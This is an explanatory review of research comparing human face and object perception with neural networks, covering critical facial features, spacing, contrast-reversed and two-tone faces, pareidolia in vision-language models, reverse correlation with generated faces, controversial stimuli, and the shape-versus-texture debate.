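The researchers trained one CNN on 300 photographs of each of 1,000 people. It reached 96.5% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test of whether two photographs show the same person, on which people score about 97.5%. Changing the critical features moved the network's embeddings much further than changing the non-critical ones. A CNN of the same design trained on objects scored 69.8%, and its distances for the four comparisons differed much less. The face-trained network came closer to the human ratings, though some statistically reliable differences remained.

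The two networks represented faces similarly until the last three to five layers, where the face-trained network became more sensitive to critical features. This suggested that an object-trained network might need only a little retraining on faces. Retraining its final stage raised its accuracy to 83.3%, and retraining one more stage as well raised it to 95.7%. After that, its pattern of distances was nearly the same as that of the network trained on faces from the start.

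Across the 17 layers of the face-trained network, sensitivity to critical features had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy. This is limited evidence of a link between the two, because both rise with depth, and any two quantities that rise with depth will correlate strongly across the layers of a single network.

*Concurrent emergence of view invariance, sensitivity to critical features* (Rosemblaum, Guy and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence. It compared networks trained on 64 combinations of people and photographs, which Guy and colleagues later reused to study the inversion effect. Sensitivity to critical features required both many people and many photographs of each. With fewer than 10 people, or fewer than 5 photographs of each, accuracy never exceeded 75%, however large the other number was. Networks with little training responded to the edits much as a comparison of raw pixels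 would. Across the 64 training sets, sensitivity to critical features accounted for 89% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 30% for sensitivity to non-critical features.

The likely reason is that critical features look much the same from different angles. When someone turns their head by 45 degrees, the distance between their eyes in a photograph shrinks by roughly 30%, because part of that distance now runs toward or away from the camera. Their lips look about as thick as before, and their eyes stay the same colour. Lip thickness and eye colour are therefore more useful than eye spacing to a person or network learning to match front views with side views.

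Abudarham and colleagues tested this with photographs of 15 men. In the object-trained network, the representations of two photographs of one man from different angles were less similar than those of two different men facing the camera. In the late layers of the face-trained network, the two photographs of the same man were more similar. Rosemblaum and colleagues found that this tolerance of changes in viewpoint grew with training, as did sensitivity to critical features.

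Abudarham and colleagues claim only that the network uses information correlated with the critical features, not that any part of it measures lip thickness. Because their list of features came from people and included only features that have names, the experiment could show that the network responds to the features people use, but not that it uses no others.

### Changes in spacing

By Abudarham and Yovel's account, if networks use the same features as people, spacing should have little effect on how they represent a face. Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole (2024) found the opposite in *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*. They edited photographs of 48 women. To change the configuration, they moved the eyes closer together or further apart, or moved the mouth up or down. To change the features, they pasted in the eyes or mouth of one of two other women. They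 then compared opposite versions of the same face, such as versions with close-set and wide-set eyes, or versions with different women's mouths.

In two networks of quite different design, changing the spacing between facial features moved the embeddings more than swapping the features did, especially when the spacing changes involved the mouth. Part of this difference was already in the pictures, because the spacing changes also altered the pixels more. But the networks amplified the spacing changes, since the distance between the embeddings was larger than the distance between the pictures. For swapped features, the two distances were about the same.

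The two kinds of edit are hard to compare fairly. An experimenter adjusted the spacing by eye until the change was just noticeable, so there is no common scale for comparing a shifted mouth with one taken from another face. This may be why the result seems to conflict with that of Abudarham and colleagues, whose critical features included eye shape and lip thickness, which change when the eyes or mouth are swapped.

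Strehle and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that the network resembles people, because many psychologists have regarded sensitivity to configuration as a mark of human expertise. But if Burton and colleagues are right about familiar faces, a network that relied heavily on spacing would differ from people. Strehle and colleagues didn't test people on their edited faces, so their experiment can't show which interpretation is correct.

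The evidence is mixed on whether networks use the shape of a face more generally. *Efficient task generalization and humanlike face perception* (Lee, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that networks tuned on face photographs almost completely failed on faces defined by geometry alone. But in *Face-trained deep neural network shows human-like shape bias in face similarity judgments* (Strehle and Tong, 2025), a network tested on artificial faces gave shape more weight than texture, as people did.

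### Negatives and two-tone pictures

Networks fall furthest behind people on kinds of pictures that are not found in training sets. Zhao, Parde and Tong (2025), in *Convolutional neural networks lack human-level robustness*, showed people slightly blurred photographs of ten celebrities, some with light and dark reversed. They also made two-tone versions, known as Mooney faces, in which every shade of grey becomes black or white. They gave the same pictures to two CNNs, AlexNet and VGG19, trained on celebrity faces.

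| Picture | People | CNNs |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 97.1% | 96.7% |
| Blurred, contrast reversed | 69.8% | 24.2% |
| Two-tone | 76.2% | 37.5% |
| Two-tone, contrast reversed | 53.1% | 18.0% |

People and the CNNs performed almost equally well on the blurred photographs. Reversing the contrast then lowered accuracy by 27 percentage points for people and 72 for the CNNs. The difference suggests that the CNNs depended much more on the direction of contrast, or had far less other information to use without it. An experimenter who checked only whether reversal impairs recognition would have missed this difference and counted the impairment as another human effect in networks.

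Zhao and colleagues presented these results as a conference poster, and both network designs are more than ten years old. A newer network with more varied training might do better.

### Faces in objects

People often see faces in electrical outlets, wood grain and the fronts of cars, which is called *face pareidolia*. Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, tested what training leads a network to respond to such faces for human-like reasons. They trained five CNNs with the same architecture on different combinations of four tasks: recognising people, detecting faces, sorting objects and detecting objects. They then covered parts of 32 pictures of face-like objects to find which regions supported the answer "face".

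Earlier research suggests that people rely most on the parts that resemble eyes. Only the network trained both to recognise people and to sort objects did the same, with 72% of the pixels in the eye-like regions supporting "face". For the network trained only to recognise people, 46% of those pixels supported "face" and 52% supported "object". Training only to recognise people produces a human-like inversion effect, so a network can resemble people on one face test and not on another. There was only one network for each kind of training, so chance differences between networks could explain part of the result.

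Vision-language models can answer questions about these pictures in words. In *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026) asked several of these models whether a face-like region was best described as a human face, an animal face, a cartoon face, an alien face or none of these. All 400 regions were ones that people had seen as something other than human. To test whether the answers depended on the face, they also showed the models a piece of background from the same photograph, the region cut into tiles and shuffled, and a plain patch of the region's average colour. The table shows how often four of the models answered "human".

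| Model | Face-like region | Background | Shuffled tiles | Plain colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59% | 12% | 25% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 51% | 52% | 59% | 100% |
| CLIP (smaller version) | 19% | 28% | 86% | 31% |
| SmolVLM | 5% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% |

LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL have similar results in the first column, but only LLaVA-1.5's answers depended on the face-like arrangement. Qwen2-VL answered "human" for every blank patch and also when it received no image. When the researchers asked it to describe twenty of the blank patches, it described a person each time.

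LLaVA-1.5's answers depended as much on the wording of the question as on the picture. When Chen and colleagues gave only the names of the categories, without describing them as kinds of face, the model answered "human" for 11% of the face-like regions and 17% of the backgrounds. When they told the model that the picture might contain a face-like pattern, and widened "human" to include such patterns, it answered "human" for 96% of the regions and for every blank patch.

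These models have at most about seven billion parameters. Today's leading models are far larger, so the percentages may not apply to them. The controls are useful for a model of any size, because without them Qwen2-VL would appear to detect faces in objects much as LLaVA-1.5 does.

### Shared features or shared training

Dobs and colleagues conclude that the human effects result from optimisation for recognising faces, which is one of two ways to explain why networks reproduce them. On this view, telling thousands of similar faces apart as the lighting and angle change is a hard problem with few good solutions, so brains and networks that learn to do it end up using much of the same information. The critical-features experiments support this, because networks became more sensitive to the features people use as they became more accurate, even though nobody had given them information about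 which features those were.

Alternatively, an effect may only reflect what the learner practised on. If two networks were trained on upright White faces, and one relied entirely on eyebrows and the other entirely on skin texture, both would probably do worse on upside-down faces and on faces from other groups. Both would then show the human effects despite having no features in common. Similarly, the car-trained network produced an inversion effect without using any facial features.

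Bowers and colleagues, whose argument van Dyck and Gruber discuss, argue that deep networks "account for almost no results from psychological research" and that studies comparing them with people tend to neglect other explanations. Van Dyck and Gruber reply that the networks do account for some of these results, namely the inversion, Thatcher and other-race effects. They add that researchers can control a network's design and training closely enough to find the minimum conditions for an effect.

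The reply is fair as far as explaining the effects goes. The control networks provide good evidence that practice in telling faces apart is enough to produce an inversion effect. Guy and colleagues claim only this, not that practice is the sole cause in people. Their networks learned from labelled still photographs, whereas head-mounted cameras show that babies spend their first year looking mainly at about three people, in motion and from every angle.

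An inversion effect is poor evidence that networks and people use the same features, because turning a picture upside down changes all the features at once. The critical-features experiments are better evidence because they change only particular features of the face. Even these could miss a feature that a network uses and people don't. Zhao and colleagues' results give reason to suspect such differences, because people and CNNs were equally accurate until the pictures became unusual. Lack of practice might explain the CNNs' failures, but people rarely practise on photographic negatives either, and they still recognised more than two-thirds of them.

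## Experiments with computer-generated faces that isolate the features used

Editing a photograph tests only the features the experimenter thought to edit. Unedited photographs are a problem because their features vary together. Men tend to have both thicker eyebrows and heavier jaws than women, so a person who judges sex by eyebrows and a network that judges it by jaws will agree about most photographs. Incidental details can also vary with the subject, as the copyright tags did with the horses.

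Computer-generated faces avoid this problem because an experimenter can vary each property independently of the others.

### Building a face from numbers

A *generative face model* is a program that turns a list of numbers into a picture of a face. The one that Daube and colleagues used at the University of Glasgow came from three-dimensional scans of 357 people. It stores *shape* as the positions of 4,735 points on the surface of the head, and *texture* separately, as the colouring of that surface. Each has its own formula, which for shape is

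$$\text{shape} = \text{average for sex, age and ethnicity} + w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + \dots + w_{355}\, p_{355}$$

The *p*'s are patterns of difference between the scanned people and the average for their group, and the *w*'s are how much of each pattern a face has. A new set of *w*'s gives a new face. Keeping the *w*'s but switching to another group's average makes the same person older, or produces something like a sibling of the other sex. The program can then draw the head from any angle and in any light.

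Computer-generated faces allow experiments that would be almost impossible with photographs from the web. In *Using Psychophysical Methods to Understand Mechanisms of Face Identification*, Xu, Garrod and colleagues trained a network on invented people, showing some only with their heads turned one way and the rest only with their heads turned the other way. They then tested the network with the angles swapped. It still recognised people well when only their expressions were new, but did much worse with new angles or new lighting.

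### Reverse correlation

*Reverse correlation* is a way to infer which features caused people's answers. The experimenter varies the features at random, records the answer to each picture, and compares the pictures that got different answers.

Suppose the faces vary only in eyebrow thickness and nose width, and someone rates how much each face resembles a particular friend. Faces with thick eyebrows average 4.5 and faces with thin ones average 2.5, while faces with wide noses and faces with narrow noses both average 3.5. Wide noses are equally common among the thick-browed and thin-browed faces, so the eyebrows must have caused the difference.

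*Revealing the information contents of memory within the stimulus information representation framework* (Schyns, Zhan and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which people were told that half of the pictures they saw contained a hidden face, though all of them were random black and white pixels. Correlating each pixel with the answer "face" still produced a *classification image*, a picture of what each person was looking for.

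Pixel noise requires few assumptions about which features matter, but it is impractical for realistic faces. An eyebrow is a cluster of many related pixels, and random noise almost never produces one. Random numbers fed into a generative model produce a plausible face every time, so the experiment needs fewer trials. But Schyns and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can find only features that the model can vary. Kuuramo and Kurki (2025), in *Facial feature representations in visual working memory*, instead morph each facial feature independently to find out which ones people remember.

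Song, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Implementation-Independent Representation for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Humans in Processing Faces*, used reverse correlation to compare people with networks. They took one face midway between the average man and the average woman, and covered it with random patterns of light and dark stripes, from very broad to very fine. Sixteen people judged 1,000 of these pictures each, and VGG-Face judged 20,000 after some extra training in telling men from women. The classification image was

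$$\text{average noise when the answer was "female"} - \text{average noise when it was "male"}$$

The classification images from people and from VGG-Face had a correlation of 0.73. The researchers then gave AlexNet, originally trained on objects, the same extra training. It learned to classify 89.3% of photographs correctly, but its classification image had a correlation of −0.04 with the human one. The table shows these correlations by stripe width.

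| Stripes across the picture | VGG-Face and people | AlexNet and people |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (broadest) | 0.87 | −0.28 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 32 (finest) | 0.11 | 0.03 |

VGG-Face therefore resembled people mainly in its use of broad areas of light and dark. A network with the same design but trained on objects also produced an image unlike the human one, so the design doesn't explain the difference.

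The AlexNet result is hard to interpret. Song and colleagues used each classification image as a template to sort 26,902 real faces. The human and VGG-Face templates separated women from men by about 1.6 standard deviations, but AlexNet's separated them by only 0.35, and in the wrong direction. AlexNet itself sorted real faces well, so its template must have missed most of the features it used. The network may have responded to the stripes in a way that had little to do with how it processes photographs, or it may have used combinations of features that an average can't capture. The experiment gives good evidence that VGG-Face and people share some coarse features, but weaker evidence about which features AlexNet uses.

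### Remembering four colleagues

Daube and colleagues studied which training goals lead a network to keep the information that people use to recognise a familiar face. They took their human data from an earlier experiment, *Modelling Face Memory Reveals Task-generalizable Representations* (2019), in which fourteen people judged from memory how much random faces looked like four colleagues from their institute. On each trial, they saw six faces matched to one colleague's sex, age and ethnicity, picked the one most like that colleague, and rated the resemblance from 1 to 6. Each person completed 1,800 trials for each colleague, or 7,200 in all.

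The researchers trained five networks on generated pictures of 2,004 people, including the four colleagues. All five encoded the pictures with the same design, but they had different goals:

- a triplet network learned to put pictures of the same person close together, as FaceNet does;
- a classifier learned to name the person;
- a second classifier learned to name the person and also report properties such as age, expression, angle and lighting;
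- an *autoencoder* learned to compress each picture into 512 numbers and rebuild the picture from them;
- a view-invariant autoencoder learned to rebuild each face as it would look from the front, whatever angle it was shown.

For each pairing of participant and colleague, the researchers fitted a weighted sum of a network's activations to most of the ratings and used it to predict the rest. The view-invariant autoencoder predicted the ratings best, closely followed by the ordinary autoencoder. Both did about as well as the face model's own shape parameters, and the three networks trained to identify people did worse.

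Adding the shape numbers to those from either autoencoder didn't improve the predictions, which suggests that the autoencoders had already kept the shape information that mattered to people. The researchers could reconstruct the three-dimensional face most accurately from the autoencoders and least accurately from the triplet network. Their explanation is that a network must keep the whole shape of a face to rebuild it, but may need only a few isolated features to tell 2,004 people apart.

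The face model's texture numbers could not predict the ratings. This is surprising, since people in other experiments recognised faces about equally well from shape or pigmentation. Perhaps the random textures varied in ways that had little effect on how much a face resembled these colleagues.

A much simpler method, which summarised the raw pixels of each picture in 512 numbers without a neural network, nearly matched the autoencoders. Every face in the rating experiment looked straight ahead in the same light, so a change in shape always changed the pixels in much the same way. To test whether the method would work without this consistency, the researchers asked twelve new people to identify the colleagues with their heads turned 30 degrees, aged to 80, or changed to the other sex. The pixel method matched people poorly on turned heads, where the view-invariant autoencoder did best, but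 it did slightly better than the autoencoder on aged faces.

These results show what information a network retains, not what it relies on. Daube and colleagues tried to predict people's ratings directly from distances between a network's representations, without fitting any weights, and failed. An autoencoder also doesn't identify faces, so it has no identifications to compare with a person's. The fitted weights had to differ between people. Models fitted to a participant's own ratings predicted those ratings better than other participants' ratings did, so participants consistently used different information from one another.

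### When very different models agree

In *Face dissimilarity judgments are predicted by representational distance*, Jozwik, O'Keeffe and colleagues (2022) tested sixteen models and ran into the same problem that the pixel method's success had raised. They used the Basel Face Model, a generative model built from scans of 200 adults, to make 232 pairs of faces, with a wide range of distances between the two faces in a pair. Twenty-six people arranged the pairs on a touchscreen, placing those whose faces looked most different at the top.

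VGG-Face predicted the arrangements best, but several very different models came close, including a network trained on objects and GIST, an old method that summarises the edges in a picture. The distance between the numbers that describe two faces in the Basel model also did well, even though it is calculated without a picture. The average correlation between two models' predictions was 0.81. Models based only on the positions and spacing of facial landmarks did worse, which fits the evidence that people rely little on spacing.

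There are two likely reasons for so much agreement. First, all the faces looked straight ahead in the same light, which Jozwik and colleagues acknowledge makes it harder to reject models that simply compare images. Second, two faces with very different shapes usually differ in colouring and pixels too, so almost any reasonable measure will rank the pairs in a similar order, whichever features it uses.

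### Choosing pictures that models disagree about

*Controversial stimuli* are pictures chosen because models disagree about them. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, introduced the method with handwritten digits, which many programs already read almost perfectly. To compare two models, A and B, they started with random noise and gradually changed it until A saw a 7 and B saw a 3. In its simplest form, the score they tried to raise was

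$$\text{controversy} = \min\{\,p_A(7),\; p_B(3)\,\}$$

If model A assigns 7 a probability of 0.9 and model B assigns 3 a probability of 0.8, the score is 0.8. If B assigns 3 a probability of only 0.1, the score is 0.1. The score is the smaller of the two probabilities, so it is high only when both models are confident. The full version also requires each model to assign a low probability to the other's answer.

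A person who looks at a controversial picture can't agree with both models, so at least one of them must be a poor guide to human vision on that picture. Experimenters who use *adversarial examples*, which are pictures altered to make a model give a wrong answer, have to assume that people would still give the original answer. Controversial pictures have the advantage of not requiring this assumption.

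Thirty people rated 720 controversial pictures and 100 ordinary digits. Many of the pictures that two standard classifiers labeled differently didn't look like any digit to people, so both classifiers were wrong. The model that best matched people's answers was a generative one, which had learned what pictures of each digit look like rather than only how to tell the digits apart, but it still didn't fully explain those answers.

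Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, adapted the method to distances between faces, using six networks and ninety people. No network was clearly best on random pairs or on pairs spaced evenly from identical to very different. On the evenly spaced pairs, all six came close to the *noise ceiling*, the best score any model could reach given how much people's judgments vary. On controversial pairs, the best network was one trained in *inverse rendering*, which means recovering the numbers used to generate a face from its image. However, the test faces came from the same generator as its training faces, which gave it an advantage.

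### Six models and 864 people

Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, ran a much larger experiment to test whether that result would hold for other kinds of face. They again compared six CNNs with the same design. Two learned to identify people and two were autoencoders, with one of each pair trained on photographs and the other on generated faces. The fifth learned inverse rendering from generated faces, and the sixth learned to classify objects in photographs.

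To build a controversial set, the researchers start with 72 random pairs of faces, grouped into twelve trials of six. They treat each network in turn as if it were the human participant, and measure how different it finds the two faces in each pair. They then calculate how well two others predict these distances. One is a second copy of the same network, trained from a different random starting point, and the other is whichever rival predicts them best. If the correlations are *s*(copy) and *s*(rival), the value of the set for that network is

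$$u = -e^{-10\,[\,s(\text{copy}) - s(\text{rival})\,]}$$

A set of faces scores −2.7 if the rival predicts better than the copy by 0.1, −0.37 if the copy predicts better by 0.1, and −0.002 if the copy predicts better by 0.6. Because the score can improve only slightly once a network is easy to tell from its rivals, the procedure concentrates on networks that are still easy to confuse. Including the second copy prevents the procedure from choosing faces that only reveal chance differences between training runs.

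A computer then adjusts the numbers that define all 144 faces, step by step, to raise the average value across the networks and their layers. Limits on those numbers, or a face detector for photorealistic faces, keep the pictures looking like normal faces.

The 864 participants each arranged one set of face pairs, either controversial or random, from "same person" to most different. Some sets had frontal faces from the Basel model, others had Basel faces with the two heads in each pair turned 45 degrees apart, and the rest had photorealistic faces from the image generator StyleGAN3. For each network, the researchers used the layer that best predicted how the other participants arranged the same set.

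The last column of the table shows how far the closest network was from the noise ceiling, which is estimated by predicting each person from the average of the others. The gap is measured in Fisher's *z*, a stretched correlation scale, so a gap of 0.44 could mean, for example, a correlation of 0.60 for the ceiling and 0.25 for the network.

| Faces | Pairs | Networks that did best | Smallest gap |
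|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal | Random | No clear winner | 0.14 |
| Frontal | Controversial | All except the identifier and autoencoder trained on generated faces | 0.25 |
| Turned | Random | Inverse rendering; identifier (generated faces); autoencoder (photographs) | 0.50 |
| Turned | Controversial | Inverse rendering; autoencoder (photographs) | 0.47 |
| Photorealistic | Random | Identifier (photographs) | 0.42 |
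| Photorealistic | Controversial | Object classifier; identifier (photographs) | 0.52 |

Turning the heads widened the gap much more than choosing controversial frontal pairs did. Much of the earlier models' apparent success therefore probably depended on showing every face from the front. Controversial pairs were more useful for telling the networks apart. On turned heads, for example, the advantage of inverse rendering over the autoencoder trained on generated faces grew from 0.07 to 0.31 when the pairs were controversial.

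When Guo and colleagues combined all six conditions, three networks tied for the best match to human judgments: the inverse renderer, the object classifier and the identifier trained on photographs. All three were still well below the ceiling, by 0.44 to 0.46. Fitting the networks to human judgments would probably have narrowed these gaps, but the researchers deliberately didn't do this.

### Which training goals make networks more like people

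The 2021 and 2026 results seem to conflict on how well autoencoders predict people's responses. In 2021, Daube and colleagues' autoencoders, trained on generated faces, predicted them best. In 2026, Guo and colleagues' autoencoder trained on generated faces came last overall, and the one trained on photographs did well only on faces from the Basel model. Guo and colleagues suggest that having to reproduce every pixel makes an autoencoder keep low-level detail that matters little to people.

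Some of the disagreement may come from the methods. Fitting weights to each person's ratings, as Daube and colleagues did, can pick out the useful information in an autoencoder and ignore the rest, while a plain distance counts all of it. The human tasks also differed. One group compared faces with a colleague they remembered, and the other compared two strangers' faces on a screen.

The poor results for identification in 2021 may be due more to the training pictures than to the goal. Daube and colleagues trained all their networks on generated faces. In the 2026 experiment, the identifier trained on generated faces recognised 99.95% of new pictures of the people in its training set, compared with 95.7% for the one trained on photographs. Generated faces may be so easy that a network can identify them without learning the features people use. But photographs weren't always better for training.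 On turned Basel faces, the identifier trained on generated faces was closer to people.

It is difficult to say which training goal is the most human-like, because inverse rendering did best on the kind of faces it had trained on, and the identifier trained on photographs did best on faces that looked like photographs. Guo and colleagues also tested only one version of each goal and one network design. They point out that their three best networks all had to learn representations that hold up when the viewpoint or lighting changes. The inverse renderer had to output pose and lighting separately from shape and texture, while the other two had to produce the same output despite those changes. Daube and colleagues' view-invariant autoencoder similarly had to rebuild the same front view from any angle. This requirement can't be the whole explanation, though, because the networks trained to identify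 generated faces had to meet it too and did worse.

Lee and colleagues trained networks to recognise both identity and emotion. Expressions change the geometry of a face a great deal while the person stays the same. Networks trained on the identities and expressions of only four people were better at telling new people apart than standard networks trained on hundreds of people. They also relied less on texture, and the faces they confused were more like the ones people confuse.

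## Shape, texture and whole objects in people and vision models

An object's shape and texture nearly always appear together in ordinary photographs. A photograph of a cat, for example, shows both a cat's outline and a cat's fur. Researchers have been trying to separate the two since at least 2016, and they still disagree about which one networks use.

Some of the disagreement comes from ambiguous terms. *Texture* usually means a pattern that repeats across a surface, such as fur or brickwork. *Shape* has two meanings. Local shape is the form of a small part of an object, such as the curve of a mug's handle, and global shape is how all the parts fit together.

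### Cats with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 *cue-conflict* images from 16 everyday categories. Each image combines the shape of one category with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They made the images using style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another.

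Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions were neutral and told them that there was no right answer. Four CNNs classified the same images. All four had trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The researchers then counted how often the answer matched the shape and how often it matched the texture, and ignored answers that matched neither:

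$$\text{shape preference} = \frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{shape answers} + \text{texture answers}}$$

People scored 95.9%. The networks scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16).

Texture alone may be enough to classify most ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues cite work on BagNets, CNNs that can only combine information within small patches of the image. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet had the right category among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 93% for an ordinary ResNet-50. To make texture useless for classification, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting and trained a ResNet-50 on the results. Its shape preference was 81%, compared with 22% for a ResNet-50 trained on the original photographs. They concluded that the preference for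 texture came from the training pictures and not from the design of CNNs.

In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, also published in 2018, Baker, Lu and colleagues used a simpler conflict between shape and texture. They filled the silhouettes of 40 objects with textures from other objects and left the background blank. VGG-19's top answer matched the shape for five pictures, the texture for four, and neither for the other 31, so this experiment provides much less support for the idea that models rely on texture more than shape.

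VGG-19 also had trouble when there was no competing texture. Its top five guesses included the right answer for 20 of 40 plain black silhouettes, but for only 2 of 40 outline drawings, which people named easily. It often labelled the outlines "envelope", probably because photographs of envelopes also show thin black lines on white. Poor results on unusual pictures can therefore reflect the pictures' unfamiliarity as well as the features a network uses. Geirhos and colleagues chose style transfer partly to reduce this problem.

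### Objections to the cue-conflict test

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) made three objections to how Geirhos and colleagues built and ran their test.

They argue that the textures were not pure, because style transfer also copies colours and pieces of contour. A network that answers "chair" to a boat painted with a chair texture may be responding to fragments of chair legs. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) later found evidence for this concern in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. They asked people to identify either the shape or the texture in cue-conflict images. Agreement was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If people can't agree on an image's texture, it is unclear what a network's "texture answer" means.

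Burgert and colleagues also object that style transfer covers the background as well as the object. This gives texture an advantage, because CNNs use evidence from the whole image. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) had already tested this by making the backgrounds white and then gradually restoring the texture. ResNet-50's preference for texture rose in proportion. Geirhos and colleagues had found something similar in a control experiment that confined the texture to the object's silhouette. The CNNs still tended towards texture, but less strongly.

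The remaining objection is that the icons the human participants clicked on could have encouraged them to answer by shape, because they were simple drawings that showed each category by its shape. This may have inflated the 95.9%, but it probably doesn't explain most of it. Another ten people still showed a substantial preference for shape when Geirhos and colleagues told them to ignore it and choose the texture. Baker and colleagues' participants, who wrote down their answers without seeing any icons, recognised silhouettes without difficulty.

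### Removing one cue at a time

Instead of putting cues in conflict, Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. They used 800 photographs from 16 categories and made four altered versions of each:

- to disrupt global shape, they cut the photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces;
- to disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6 by 6 grid;
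- to weaken texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges;
- to remove colour, they converted the photograph to greyscale.

Twenty people each saw one version of every photograph for a fifth of a second and chose from a list of written category names. The table shows the percentage of their original accuracy that people and some of the networks kept.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
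|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (newer CNN) | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| EfficientNet (CNN) | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| DeiT (vision transformer) | 94 | 73 | 93 | 97 |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, and that better training can greatly reduce this reliance. The two ResNet-50s are good evidence for the second claim because they have the same design. But the newer training included techniques such as blanking out parts of the picture, which may have prepared the network for shuffled pieces. Newer training also didn't help every network, as EfficientNet's 24% shows.

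The first claim is weaker because the alterations were not equally strong. Burgert and colleagues found that the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. If the filter had removed as much texture as the shuffle removed shape, ResNet-50 might have lost much more than a fifth of its accuracy. Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet.

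Comparing people with networks avoids the first of these problems, because both were tested on the same altered photographs. Weakening the texture lowered people's accuracy by 2% and the standard ResNet-50's by 20%. So this network depended on texture more than people did, even in the experiment that is supposed to refute texture bias. CLIP came closest to people overall.

The features a network relies on also depend on the kind of images it is trained on. Burgert and colleagues found that ResNet-50s trained on medical images generally depended more on colour, while those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. Fields and housing estates have no standard outline, so it makes sense to rely on texture.

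### Why preference and reliance can disagree

A network can strongly prefer a cue that it doesn't need. A cue-conflict test measures *preference*, meaning which cue determines the answer when two cues conflict. Removing a cue instead measures *reliance*, meaning how much the system needs that cue when the others are still there.

Suppose a classifier adds up points for each category. A matching shape is worth 2 points and a matching texture is worth 3.

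| Picture | Points for "cat" | Points for "elephant" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 5 | 0 | Cat |
| Cat without texture | 2 | 0 | Cat |
| Cat without shape | 3 | 0 | Cat |
| Cat shape, elephant texture | 2 | 3 | Elephant |

When shape and texture conflict, this classifier always labels the image by its texture, but removing the texture from an ordinary image of a cat never changes the label. Geirhos and colleagues would therefore find that it has a complete preference for texture, while Burgert and colleagues would find that it doesn't rely on texture at all.

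The cue-conflict score can also hide a classifier's reliance on texture. Suppose that a matching shape adds 3 points to a class's total and a matching texture adds 2, but cats and foxes have such similar shapes that a cat's outline adds 3 points to both. The classifier then needs texture to tell cats from foxes. Given a cat with elephant skin, it gives 3 points to "cat", 3 to "fox" and 2 to "elephant". It never answers "elephant", and the score ignores "fox" answers, so the classifier appears to have a complete preference for shape.

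The two measures help predict different failures. Preference matters when a picture contains misleading evidence, such as fur on a toy car, and reliance matters when evidence is missing, for instance because fog or a cheap camera has blurred the surfaces. Because the measures differ, ResNet-50 could both prefer texture, as Geirhos and colleagues reported, and rely on local shape, as Burgert and colleagues reported.

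### Whether pieces of contour count as shape

Kayyam (2026) replies to Burgert and colleagues in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML. Kayyam argues that suppressing a cue leaves some of it behind, which makes the results hard to interpret, and that a model sensitive to shape won't necessarily follow shape when cues conflict. Kayyam adds in the abstract that much of the evidence for shape use reflects responses to local fragments of contour, which is not the same as understanding an object's global shape.

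The best-known evidence for this distinction comes from Baker and colleagues. They took six silhouettes that VGG-19 recognised, including a camel, a hammer and a violin, and made two altered versions of each. In one, they rearranged the parts, which changed the global shape but preserved most of the local contours. In the other, they kept the global shape but gave the outline saw-toothed edges.

| Silhouette | VGG-19 (right answer in top five) | People (one-second view) |
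|---|---|---|
| Parts rearranged | 5 of 6 | 23% |
| Jagged edges | 0 of 6 | 92% |

VGG-19 sometimes classified the jagged silhouettes as poodles or other curly-haired dogs. The experiment used only six objects and one network, so it can't establish how general the pattern is, but the reversal between people and VGG-19 is striking.

The human result seems to conflict with Burgert and colleagues' finding that people kept 97% of their accuracy on photographs cut into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled. The results probably differ because a shuffled photograph of a cat still contains eyes, ears and fur, while a rearranged silhouette contains only bits of outline. People can use global shape when they have little else, but they don't need it when a few parts identify the object. Shuffling photographs is therefore a poor test of whether a person or network can perceive global shape.

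Kayyam also compared the conflict and suppression methods in a small experiment. The networks learned to tell striped squares from dotted circles, so either shape or texture was enough to solve the task. When Kayyam swapped the textures, the networks classified the images by texture. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so both methods indicated that the networks relied more on texture.

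Kayyam concludes from this that texture bias is built into CNNs. Each filter covers a small area, and the layers that summarise neighbouring responses discard exact positions. Kayyam argues that more data won't fix this and that new designs are needed, perhaps with the feedback connections found in the brain.

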